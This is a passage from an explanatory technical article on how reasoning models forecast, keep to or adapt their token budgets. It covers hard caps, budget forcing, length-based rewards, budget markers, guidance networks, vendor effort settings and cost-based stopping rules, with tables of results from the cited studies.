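The stated levels matched the actual ones 87% to 92% of the time. This may overstate the model's foresight, because Level 0 covers everything below 256 tokens, and a model that writes mostly short solutions could often be right by always choosing it. The reward also encourages the model to make its solutions fit the stated level. In one example, the model before reinforcement learning spent 297 tokens on the first two problems and ran out of tokens during the third. After reinforcement learning, it lowered its stated level for the first problem, solved the same two in 183 tokens and had enough left to finish the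 third.

The budget can still fail when a method is longer than it looks. Asked for the smallest five-digit palindrome divisible by 11, the trained model stated Level 0 and began checking candidates one at a time. It tried 10001, then 11111, then 12221, skipping the answer, 10901. It was still listing candidates when it reached the 512-token limit, so it never got to the third problem, which was easy.

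### Letting another model set the budget

The model that sets a budget doesn't have to be the one that reasons. In the method of Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Plan and Budget*, a small chat model with 8 billion parameters splits a question into parts and rates the difficulty of each. A formula then divides the total budget $B$ among the parts:

$$b_j = B\,\frac{w_j\,\rho_j}{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k}$$

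Here $w_j$ is the rated difficulty of part $j$, and $\rho_j$ is a weight that can favour the early parts, where a mistake does the most damage. Suppose the total is 600 tokens, the difficulties are 1, 2 and 1, and the position weights are 3, 2 and 1. The products are 3, 4 and 1, so the parts get 225, 300 and 75 tokens. The reasoning model receives the parts and their budgets in its prompt and gets no extra training.

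These are the results on MATH-500 for the version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen with 32 billion parameters:

| Budget in the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 89.8% | 2,105 |
| One for the whole question | 89.6% | 1,526 |
| Equal for each part | 90.2% | 1,441 |
| By difficulty | 90.5% | 1,486 |
| By difficulty, with more for early parts | 90.0% | 1,336 |

Setting a single budget for the whole question achieved three-quarters of the largest token saving. Weighting the parts of the question by difficulty used slightly more tokens than weighting them equally. On TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks, difficulty weights raised this model's success rate from 20.7% to 23.3% but lowered the rates of the other three models. The small model's difficulty estimates therefore brought little consistent benefit, while the instruction to be brief clearly helped.

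The reasoning model also followed the budgets only loosely. When Lin and colleagues raised the total from 25 tokens for every question to between 200 and 600, depending on difficulty, the average length rose only from 1,294 tokens to 1,572. The model still went over budget by about a thousand tokens or more on average. Without training or a hard limit, the reasoning model may not keep to a budget even when the planner chooses a sensible one.

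### Setting a new budget at each step

An agent can also budget one step at a time. In a prompt from *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), an agent gets a total token budget for a task it completes by writing code in several steps. Before each step, it must state how many tokens it will use for reasoning and code, then keep to that number. After the step, it learns how many tokens it used and how many are left, and plans again.

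This replaces one long forecast with several short ones, and the agent can use the error in each to improve the next. The budget also counts only what the agent writes, not the replies from the software it operates, so this agent, unlike the coding agents, doesn't have to predict how long those replies will be.

In a small experiment, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta let three models revise their exam plans after every problem, on two AIME exams each. The models used on average three times as many tokens for replanning as for solving the problems, counting the text they had to reread. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score fell from 7.5 to 6.0, while the other two models improved. Stating one number at the start of each step takes far fewer tokens than rewriting a plan for 30 problems, but it can't identify which problems an agent should leave out.

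## How can a model keep to a budget that someone else sets?

When a user or a program sets the budget, the model only has to stay within it, without forecasting how much it will reason or committing to a figure. This requires tracking how many tokens the model has written and bringing the reasoning to a useful end before the budget runs out. The model can do both jobs itself, or engineers can use an outside program for one or both.

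### Cutting the reasoning off

The simplest control doesn't require the model to keep track of the budget. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes software that counts tokens while the model reasons. When the count reaches the budget, the software forces the model to write the end-of-thinking token, then switches itself off so that the model can write its answer normally. If the model is in the middle of a sentence, it gets up to 10% more tokens to finish it, so reasoning with a budget of 1,000 tokens ends by token 1,100 at the latest.

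The cap sets the stopping probability to 1 at the limit and doesn't change the earlier probabilities. It works even if the model isn't told its budget. The model that reasons also doesn't have to write the answer. *Star Elastic* (2026), which describes the same kind of cap in NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models, uses a larger version of a model to reason and a smaller one to write the answer.

A cap keeps a model within its budget but doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse Qwen3.5-4B does under a cap. This small open model averages 27,300 tokens on AIME problems when allowed 64,000. They compared two ways of enforcing the same total. A plain cut-off ends the whole response, so a run that is still reasoning scores nothing. A forced answer ends only the reasoning: the software inserts the end-of-thinking token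 and the opening words of an answer, and the model completes it in at most 120 more tokens on AIME, 16 on GPQA Diamond and 1,024 on LiveCodeBench.

| Test | Total tokens allowed | Accuracy, plain cut-off | Accuracy, forced answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME | 4,216 | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| | 16,504 | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| | 32,888 | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,112 | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| | 16,400 | 69.5% | 75.8% |
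| | 32,784 | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5,120 | 5.3% | 19.8% |
| | 17,408 | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| | 33,792 | 42.7% | 48.4% |

At the smallest budgets, the model had almost never finished, so the plain cut-off scored close to zero. Forcing an answer recovered most of the lost accuracy on GPQA but little on AIME. Guessing explains part of the difference, because GPQA questions have four options, so a guess is right a quarter of the time, while an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. But the 60% score on GPQA is far above the 25% expected from guessing. On many of the science questions, the model must have been close to its answer after 4,000 tokens, although it would normally have written about 11,000. A cap therefore reduces accuracy less when the model gets close to its answer early in its reasoning.

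### Making the model go on

A cap sets only an upper limit on reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, which can also set a lower limit. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. If the model reasoned for too long, the software inserted the end-of-thinking token. If the model was about to produce that token too soon, the software blocked it and added "Wait". The forecast from Merzouk and colleagues' probe rose at the same word.

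In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. The software added "Wait", and the model went through the word again and counted three. On AIME 2024, adding "Wait" raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers on 30 problems. The gain levelled off after the software had kept the model from stopping about six times, and doing this too often could send the model into a loop.

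Later work found the method less reliable. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adding "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. On most problems, the model repeated its earlier answer, and on others it switched back and forth between answers. A model can therefore meet a minimum length without doing any more useful reasoning.

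### Putting the number in the prompt

The budget can also go in the prompt, which leaves the model to count its own tokens and stop in time. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 struggled to do this, and Muennighoff and colleagues found the same with their own model. In five evaluations with different token limits, its reasoning stayed within the limit in only two. They concluded that the model could not reliably count tokens, even after training meant to teach it to.

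They then stated the limit as a number of steps, each of about 100 tokens, since steps should be easier to count. When the model had fewer steps, it wrote more in each one, so the total number of tokens stayed about the same.

Zavidnyi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B, at the start of its reasoning, that it had a budget of 4,000 tokens, but let it write up to 64,000. Its average length on AIME fell from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, nearly six times the budget, and its accuracy stayed at 76.1%. When they told the model that it had 16,000 tokens, it again averaged 23,400. Mentioning a budget made the model write a little less, but the size of the budget made no difference.

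### Rewarding the right length

Training can make a model respond to the number itself. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model descended from DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on mathematics problems that each ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens. They picked the number at random between 100 and 4,000. If $n$ is the target and $\ell$ the actual length, the reward was

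$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. They called the resulting model L1-Exact. A further 120 steps of training produced L1-Max, which treats the number as a ceiling. Its reward for a correct answer was

$$r = \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(n - \ell) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earned nothing. For a target of 1,000 tokens, and with the same $\alpha$ in both formulas, the rewards are:

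| Response | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Training rewards L1-Exact for stretching a 600-token solution to 1,000 tokens, but rewards L1-Max for leaving it short. Both rewards weight correctness well above length. A correct answer from L1-Exact scores less than a wrong one of the right length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. The penalty depends on how many tokens the answer misses by, not on the size of the miss relative to the target. A miss of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03 whether the target is 200 or 4,000, so the training does little to enforce proportional accuracy on small budgets.

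Aggarwal and Welleck tested budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target, but long and short runs cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18.4%, or about 370 tokens on a budget of 2,000. Another 500 steps of training cut it to 10.0% but slightly reduced accuracy on the largest budgets.

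The model kept to its budget less closely outside mathematics. On general-knowledge questions, the average length was off by 41%, mainly at the larger budgets. These questions rarely need long reasoning, so the model had little useful reasoning to add.

At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of budget forcing on the same starting model. Budget forcing often cut the reasoning off in the middle, while L1 had learned to fit its reasoning within the budget. But L1 also had 700 more steps of training on mathematics, all with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, so better control of length may not explain the whole gap. A version of the starting model trained under the same limit but without length targets scored about one point higher than L1-Exact.

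L1-Exact was given a problem that involved finding the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With a budget of 512 tokens, it used a sound method but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave the wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right and reached the correct answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as common in L1's 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones, so the budget changed how it reasoned as well as how much it wrote.

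Other developers have adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes training the model for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and then about 100 with the reward that treats the budget as a ceiling. The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Counting is not the same as stopping

L1's reward doesn't require the model to report how much it has written, so it doesn't show whether the model misses its budget because it miscounts or because it fails to act on the count. *LARFT* trained the two skills separately, using ordinary writing tasks instead of reasoning, with targets of 10 to 4,000 words.

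To teach counting, the researchers trained the model to read a text and then give the number of words in it. This barely affected how well it wrote to a requested length. On a benchmark of length instructions, Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 40.9 to 40.7.

Counting practice did help when the models were then rewarded for hitting the target length. They scored 3.9 points higher on average than models that received the reward without the practice. Training both skills together added another 3.0 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the deviation from the target fell from 31% before training to 17% with the length reward alone, and to 11% with counting practice as well.

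Probes fitted to the same model also suggest that counting and planning are separate. A probe could read a response's length from its last token as early as the second layer, but could predict the length from the first token only from about the tenth layer onwards. However, the prompt stated the target length, so the probe at the first token may have been detecting the instruction rather than a plan.

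### A limit the prompt never mentions

Training can also accidentally teach a model to limit the length of its responses. Reinforcement learning on long responses is expensive, so developers usually cap their length, and a response that reaches the cap without an answer gets no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small models this way and found that the models learned to stay within the cap by habit.

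Training Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 4,000 tokens raised its accuracy on AIME at that budget by 34.8 percentage points. When the researchers then allowed 64,000 tokens, the model still averaged only about 5,000, and its accuracy was 30.2 points lower than before training. In terms of the formula in the previous section, the training had changed the model's default length but not how strongly it follows a stated budget.

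To find out what causes this, they compared several kinds of training. The first two trained versions in this table used reinforcement learning with a cap of 8,000 tokens. The last two learned to imitate the model's own correct solutions, each with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Training | AIME accuracy at 8,000 tokens | AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
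| Unfinished runs score zero | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Unfinished runs have to answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Solutions that ended naturally | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Solutions cut short, then forced to answer | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The last two versions learned from reasoning of similar length, so length alone can't explain why only one of them lost accuracy at 64,000 tokens. The version trained on solutions that ended naturally learned to stop when it had finished, while the version trained on truncated solutions learned to stop in the middle of an argument.

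When the researchers added "Wait" up to four times to make the model with the 4,000-token cap continue, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens per problem, but its AIME accuracy with 64,000 tokens available did not change. They don't know whether the model encodes the cap as a number or has come to prefer shorter solutions.

### Showing the model what is left

If a model is bad at counting its tokens, software can count them and pass the result to the model. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) inserts a special token into the reasoning after each eighth of the budget to mark how much remains. These markers appear every 250 tokens with a budget of 2,000 and every 1,000 tokens with a budget of 8,000, so the model has to learn only eight markers, whatever the budget.

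A running total barely helped the agents in *BAGEN*, which had to judge how much work was left in a task. The model here has an easier job because it doesn't have to predict how long its reasoning would naturally take. It only has to see that a quarter of the budget remains and start wrapping up.

Wen and colleagues taught two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 to use the markers, first from examples and then with reinforcement learning. For a budget $B$ and a length $\ell$, the part of the reward that depends on length was

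$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \gamma\left(\frac{B-\ell}{B}\right)^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one that goes over. With a budget of 2,000, a response of 1,600 tokens earns 0.96, one of 2,400 earns 0.36, and one of 2,500 earns nothing. This part made up 15% of the total reward, compared with 70% for a correct answer.

Training began with budgets of 6,000 tokens, moved down in stages to 2,000, and ended with a mixture of budgets. The table shows how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished within the budget on MATH-500. When accuracy was measured, software cut off any run that reached the limit and gave the model 50 more tokens to answer.

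| Budget | Finished in time, after the 6,000-token stage | Finished in time, after all stages | Accuracy, after all stages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 47.0% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 67.8% | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 76.2% | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 97.2% | 87.4% |

The markers were present at every stage, so they can't explain why adherence improved so much between the two columns. The model also needed training with tighter budgets. Even after that training, one run in five went over a budget of 2,000 tokens. Staying within a budget is also easier than hitting a target length, since a 500-token response counts as a success on any of these budgets.

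Wen and colleagues also trained a version without markers, which was less accurate. Markers at fixed intervals led to lower accuracy than markers at each eighth of the budget, and an interval of 50 tokens did worse than one of 250, so frequent markers seem to reduce accuracy. On AIME 2024, the method made little difference. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, its accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 14.8% for the original model, and both scored 28.9% with 10,000. The experiments didn't include L1, so it isn't clear whether markers work better than L1's reward.

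### Steering the choice of words

A model with no training on budgets can still meet one if software discards every run that exceeds it. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this on AIME 2024. It took an average of 8 attempts per problem to get reasoning under 5,000 tokens, 97 to get it under 4,000 and 655 to get it under 3,500. The runs that met tighter limits were more accurate. The researchers suggest that short runs tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start.

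Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, aim for the same kind of run without discarding any. They train a small separate network to forecast how much reasoning remains and use its forecasts to adjust the main model's next-token probabilities. If $y_t$ is a candidate for token $t$, $L_t$ is the remaining length and $B$ is the budget, the adjusted probability is

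$$p(y_t \mid L_t \le B - t) \propto p(y_t)\; P(L_t \le B - t \mid y_t)$$

This is Bayes' rule. The first factor on the right is the model's usual probability for the token. The second is the chance that the reasoning would end within the budget if that token came next. The software multiplies the two for every token in the vocabulary, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In the multiplication example, the model has reached 408 and gives "Wait" a probability of 73% and the end-of-thinking token 27%. If only 100 tokens of the budget remain, the network might estimate that continuing with "Wait" has a 20% chance of finishing in time, while stopping now is certain to meet the budget. Multiplying each token's probability by its chance of meeting the budget gives 0.146 for "Wait" and 0.27 for stopping, which rescale to 35% and 65%. If 2,000 tokens remained and the chance of finishing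 in time were 98%, "Wait" would stay at about 73%.

The network makes these estimates from the main model's hidden states at the latest token, taken from all layers. For each possible next token, it outputs two numbers that define a probability distribution (a gamma distribution) over the logarithm of the remaining length. The software applies the adjustment only at the start of a paragraph, where the model's next step is usually most uncertain. This adds 0.6% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

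If its forecasts were perfect at every token, the method would produce the same runs, in the same proportions, as sampling repeatedly until one is accepted. It therefore favours short solutions that the model might have written anyway and can't teach it new ones. Both the forecast and its link to the decision to stop come from outside the main model.

Li and colleagues compared this method with budget forcing on three models. They set the budget at about half of each model's usual reasoning length and matched the average number of tokens as closely as they could.

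| Model | Method | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No budget | 91.6% | 2,598 | 36.7% | 4,446 |
| | Budget forcing | 86.0% | 1,547 | 16.7% | 2,015 |
| | Budget guidance | 88.2% | 1,329 | 33.3% | 2,046 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No budget | 93.2% | 2,226 | 72.6% | 7,694 |
| | Budget forcing | 86.4% | 1,525 | 40.0% | 2,936 |
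| | Budget guidance | 90.0% | 1,288 | 56.7% | 2,873 |
| Qwen3-8B | No budget | 96.2% | 4,613 | 73.3% | 13,660 |
| | Budget forcing | 90.2% | 2,545 | 43.3% | 4,010 |
| | Budget guidance | 93.0% | 2,062 | 50.0% | 3,981 |

Guidance was more accurate in every case. The AIME gains were only two to five problems out of 30, but guidance was also ahead by 4 to 7 percentage points on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. The token counts are averages, so the comparison doesn't show how often individual runs stayed within budget. Someone who needs a guarantee that every run will do so would still have to add a cap.

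The network for Qwen3-8B worked well even though it was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It may therefore rely on signs of progress that many reasoning models share, rather than anything specific to how Qwen3-8B allocates its own reasoning.

### Keeping tokens back for the answer

If a single budget covers the whole response, a model that uses all of it on reasoning has nothing left for the answer. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides the budget in two. With 3,000 tokens, for example, the model might get 2,000 for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer. If it is still reasoning at token 2,000, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, so the answer always gets its share.

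With separate budgets for reasoning and answer, the model no longer has to save tokens for its answer, but it does have to answer from unfinished reasoning. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train DeepScaleR-1.5B to do this, with 1,000 tokens for each part. To see which part had improved, they had the original and trained models answer from each other's reasoning on AIME 2024. The columns give the budgets for reasoning and answer.

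| Reasoning by | Answer by | 500 + 1,000 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 2,000 + 1,000 | 3,000 + 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | Original | 2.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Trained | Original | 3.5% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| Original | Trained | 10.8% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| Trained | Trained | 13.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% | 27.9% |

With the smallest budget, most of the gain came from how the trained model wrote its answer. It was much better at answering from 500 tokens of unfinished reasoning, even when the original model had written them. Part of this gain may come from reasoning that moved into the answer, because the trained model's answers on AIME became slightly longer as its reasoning budget shrank.

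L1 started from the same model, so the two methods can be compared directly. On MATH-500, the model that Xu and colleagues trained got 83.6% right with an average of 1,619 tokens. L1-Max got the same score with 1,796 tokens, and L1-Exact got 79.9% with 1,959. Without any budget, the original model scored 41.0% on AIME 2024 and Xu and colleagues' model scored 35.0%, while L1-Max scored 27.1% and L1-Exact 24.2%. Xu and colleagues trained their model for 200 steps, while L1-Exact took 700 and L1-Max 820.

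Truncating a model's reasoning can still lower its score when the reasoning and the answer have separate budgets. Xu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter programming model, which scored 58.4% on LiveCodeBench with no limit, about the same as before training. It scored 47.0% with 4,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer, and 37.3% with 1,000 for each.

The success of this training seems to conflict with one of Zavidnyi and colleagues' results. They also trained a model by ending its reasoning at the cap and making it answer, but its accuracy at 8,000 tokens didn't improve. The difference probably comes from the tests. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested their model with a plain cut-off, which gave it no chance to answer from unfinished reasoning, while in Xu and colleagues' tests, software ended the reasoning just as it had in training. A model trained with this software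 still needs it when people use the model.

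## How do effort settings and stopping rules avoid the need for a forecast?

A token budget only helps if someone picks a sensible number before the reasoning starts. An effort setting removes that step because it doesn't fix the number of tokens in advance.

### What the newest models offer

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, Raschka counted roughly five or six effort settings for each of its three sizes. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models now lists seven values, from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, does not accept "none". Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, with "high" as the default. Google Cloud's Indonesian-language guide *Berpikir* lists low, medium and high for Gemini 4, plus extra-high for the Hydrogen version.

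The companies describe the main levels like this:

| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, for Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Efficient reasoning with a modest delay | Large token savings, some loss of capability | Fewer reasoning tokens, faster responses |
| Medium | A balance of quality, delay and cost | Moderate token savings | A balance of quality and delay |
| High | Hard problems where quality matters more than delay | As many tokens as the task needs | Deep reasoning for complex prompts |
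| Extra high | Long runs, if tests show a clear benefit | Long tasks, typically over 30 minutes | The most reasoning, for the hardest tasks |
| Max | The most reasoning | No limit on token spending | Not offered |

None of these descriptions gives a number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI says its models also adapt within a level, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks. At low effort, Claude may skip reasoning on an easy problem. Lower effort also makes Claude use fewer tools. The levels also differ between models. Anthropic recalibrated them for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "medium" produces a different amount of reasoning than it did on Sonnet 5.

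Anthropic has phased out fixed reasoning budgets in its newest models. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that sets a budget returns an error, and the model always determines when and how much to reason, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists the budget setting as deprecated on Claude Opus 4.6 and unsupported on Opus 4.7.

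Google has replaced token budgets with effort levels more gradually. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced the levels in November 2025, and Google Cloud now describes token budgets only for Gemini 2.5 and older models. Gemini 3 still accepts a budget so that older programs keep working, but Google warns that using one may give unexpected results on Gemini 3 Pro. Google also notes that a model may use more or fewer tokens than its budget. OpenAI's guide describes effort levels and a cap on the whole output.

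That cap, which Anthropic also offers, brings back some of the need for a forecast. If a model reaches it while still reasoning, the user may pay for thousands of tokens and get no answer. OpenAI therefore suggests that users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens at first, then adjust that number once they see how many their prompts need.

### How a model learns what "high" means

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises how several developers train models to work at different effort levels. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of DeepSeek-V4 with different length penalties, then trained a single model to imitate them. The developers of Kimi K3 set a token budget for each training problem and penalised runs that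 exceeded it. Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model an effort value on a continuous scale during reinforcement learning and penalised it for every token.

The reward behind DeepSeek-R1 had no such charge, so a correct answer earned the same after 500 tokens as after 50,000. In simplified form, a reward with a charge is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - c(e)\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the length and $c(e)$ is the charge per token, which is lower when the effort value $e$ is higher. At a charge of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens earns 0.95. At ten times that charge, it earns 0.50, and the model does better to settle for a quicker method if it has one.

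Unlike L1's reward, this one sets no target length, so the model has to learn when further tokens stop being worth their charge.

Because developers use such different methods, "high" may mean different things on two models. Sun and colleagues also point out that this training doesn't guarantee that a model will do better on a particular problem at a higher level.

### The price of another thousand tokens

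Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and 1,000 tokens cost $0.01. If the next 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 65%, they add five cents of expected value for one cent. If they would raise it from 90% to 90.5%, they add only half a cent, so the model should stop. It should continue only while the next 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point.

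In general, let $V$ be the value of a correct answer, $c$ the price of a token, and $p_t$ the chance of being right if the model answers after $t$ tokens. Another $k$ tokens are worth writing if

$$V\,(p_{t+k} - p_t) > c\,k$$

A higher effort setting acts like a lower $c$. At a price of a tenth of a cent per 1,000 tokens, the model should keep reasoning for gains as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

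In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured how the chance of success grows during reasoning. They had Qwen3-14B answer 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and stopped its reasoning at fixed points. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, unless the run had already finished, in which case they kept the answer it had given. The last two columns apply the prices from the example.

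| Stopped at | Accuracy | Value added since the row above | Most the added tokens could cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 tokens | 50.4% | | |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% | 9.6 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% | 10.8 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% | 5.8 cents | 6.1 cents |

Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens is worth the added cost, although it looks like a slight loss. When Carlon and colleagues let the model run normally on these questions, half of its runs had ended by 1,083 tokens. Fewer than half would therefore use any of the extra allowance, so the average added cost is at most about three cents.

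The price should also include the user's time. Sun and colleagues value an hour of waiting at $33.54, the average US wage. At 50 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds, so the wait adds about 19 cents to the one cent for the tokens. If the user does nothing else while waiting, reasoning is worthwhile only if it adds about 20 percentage points per 1,000 tokens.

### Deciding along the way

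A model can apply the stopping rule by estimating what the next stretch of reasoning will add, without estimating how long the whole working will be. In the multiplication example, a model that has reached 408 might be 97% likely to be right. A check of 100 tokens costs 0.1 cents, and if it raises the chance to 99%, it adds two cents of expected value. If a second check would raise the chance only to 99.05%, it would add 0.05 cents, which is less than it costs, so the model should stop after the first.

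Deciding along the way also uses information that doesn't exist at the start. Suppose half of the runs on a problem find a short method and finish in 500 tokens, while the other half need 3,000. Nobody can tell from the prompt which kind a run will be. A fixed amount of 1,500 tokens is three times what the short runs need and too little for the long ones, and using 3,000 every time wastes 2,500 tokens on each short run. If each run stops when it has finished, every run reaches an answer and the average is 1,750 tokens.

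A model can roughly follow the rule without calculating probabilities. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each token makes the end-of-thinking token more likely at points where further reasoning has rarely improved the answer enough to outweigh the penalty.

### When progress comes late

The rule can fail badly if it looks only a short way ahead. Suppose a proof needs 5,000 tokens of groundwork that don't raise the chance of success, and the next 1,000 tokens raise it from zero to 80%. The whole proof costs six cents and has an expected value of 80 cents, but a model that looks only 1,000 tokens ahead stops immediately because it sees no gain from the first 1,000.

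To avoid this, the model has to compare stopping now with the best it could do by continuing. If $W_t$ is the expected value of making the best choices from token $t$ onwards, then

$$W_t = \max\big(V p_t,\; E[W_{t+1}] - c\big)$$

The first term is the value of answering now. The second is the value of writing one more token and then choosing again. Calculating the second term still requires a forecast, because it means looking ahead to any later breakthrough.

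The estimate can be rough, however. The proof would still be worth attempting at 60,000 tokens, which cost 60 cents, and any estimate below 80,000 leads to the same decision. But someone who had to set a token budget for the proof would need to know whether it takes 6,000 tokens or 60,000.

Some problems may have no solution within the model's reach. Suppose that half the problems of a certain kind are solvable, that each 1,000 tokens have a 10% chance of solving a solvable one, and that the model recognises a solution when it finds it. After $n$ unsuccessful stretches of 1,000 tokens, the chance that the problem is solvable is

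$$\frac{0.9^n}{0.9^n + 1}$$

The chance that another 1,000 tokens will succeed is a tenth of that probability, so they are worth a cent only while that probability is above 10%. It falls below 10% after 21 failed stretches of 1,000 tokens, so the model should give up at 21,000 tokens. It can find this stopping point without a forecast by checking after each failure whether the next 1,000 tokens are still worth a cent.

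Training won't necessarily teach a model to stop as soon as progress stalls, because the reward depends on the whole run. If a certain kind of proof usually succeeds after long stretches without progress, training will favour continuing with such proofs. The model must then distinguish them from hopeless problems, which requires some of the same information as forecasting how long the reasoning will be.

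### Which questions repay more reasoning

Many methods assume that harder questions should get more tokens. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested that assumption on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled many responses to each mathematics question and sorted the questions by how often the model got them right. They then compared shorter and longer responses to the same question.

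Accuracy stayed high at almost every response length on questions that a model solved more than 75% of the time, and low at every length on questions it solved at most 25% of the time. Length mattered mainly for the questions in between, where accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and declined as responses got shorter or longer.

This fits the stopping rule. If the chance of success is already 98%, more reasoning can raise it by at most two percentage points, and if the model lacks the method a problem requires, more reasoning may not help at all. It may therefore make sense to use fewer tokens on the hardest questions than on moderately hard ones. But the comparison doesn't show that a long, wrong response would have been right if it had been shorter, since an early mistake can make a response both long and wrong.

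He and colleagues also trained models with a simple charge for length. With $y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L_{\max}$ the longest response allowed, the reward was

$$r = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

For the smallest model, this shortened responses at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved on many questions that the model had originally solved between a quarter and half of the time. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because a model that scores low on a question partly through bad luck will tend to score higher the next time, even without further training.

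The length penalty first shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's responses, but with longer training it made them longer again, mainly because wrong answers grew. He and colleagues suspect that the penalty damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution. It was so large that a correct answer of the maximum length received no more reward than an empty wrong one. When the researchers rewarded length instead, responses grew, but the models increasingly repeated themselves later in training.

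For each training question, their alternative, called CARE, samples a group of responses, sorts them by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. If the shorter half does better, for example with three of four responses correct against one of four, CARE rewards brevity on that question. If the longer half does better, it rewards length, and if the halves tie, it rewards only correctness. CARE can therefore adjust response length without estimating the right number of tokens.

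CARE cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average length by 37% compared with the untrained model. Its largest accuracy gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was four percentage points, on a 2026 mathematics competition. With small groups, the signal for any one question is noisy because a single lucky answer can determine the direction.

### Does more effort help?

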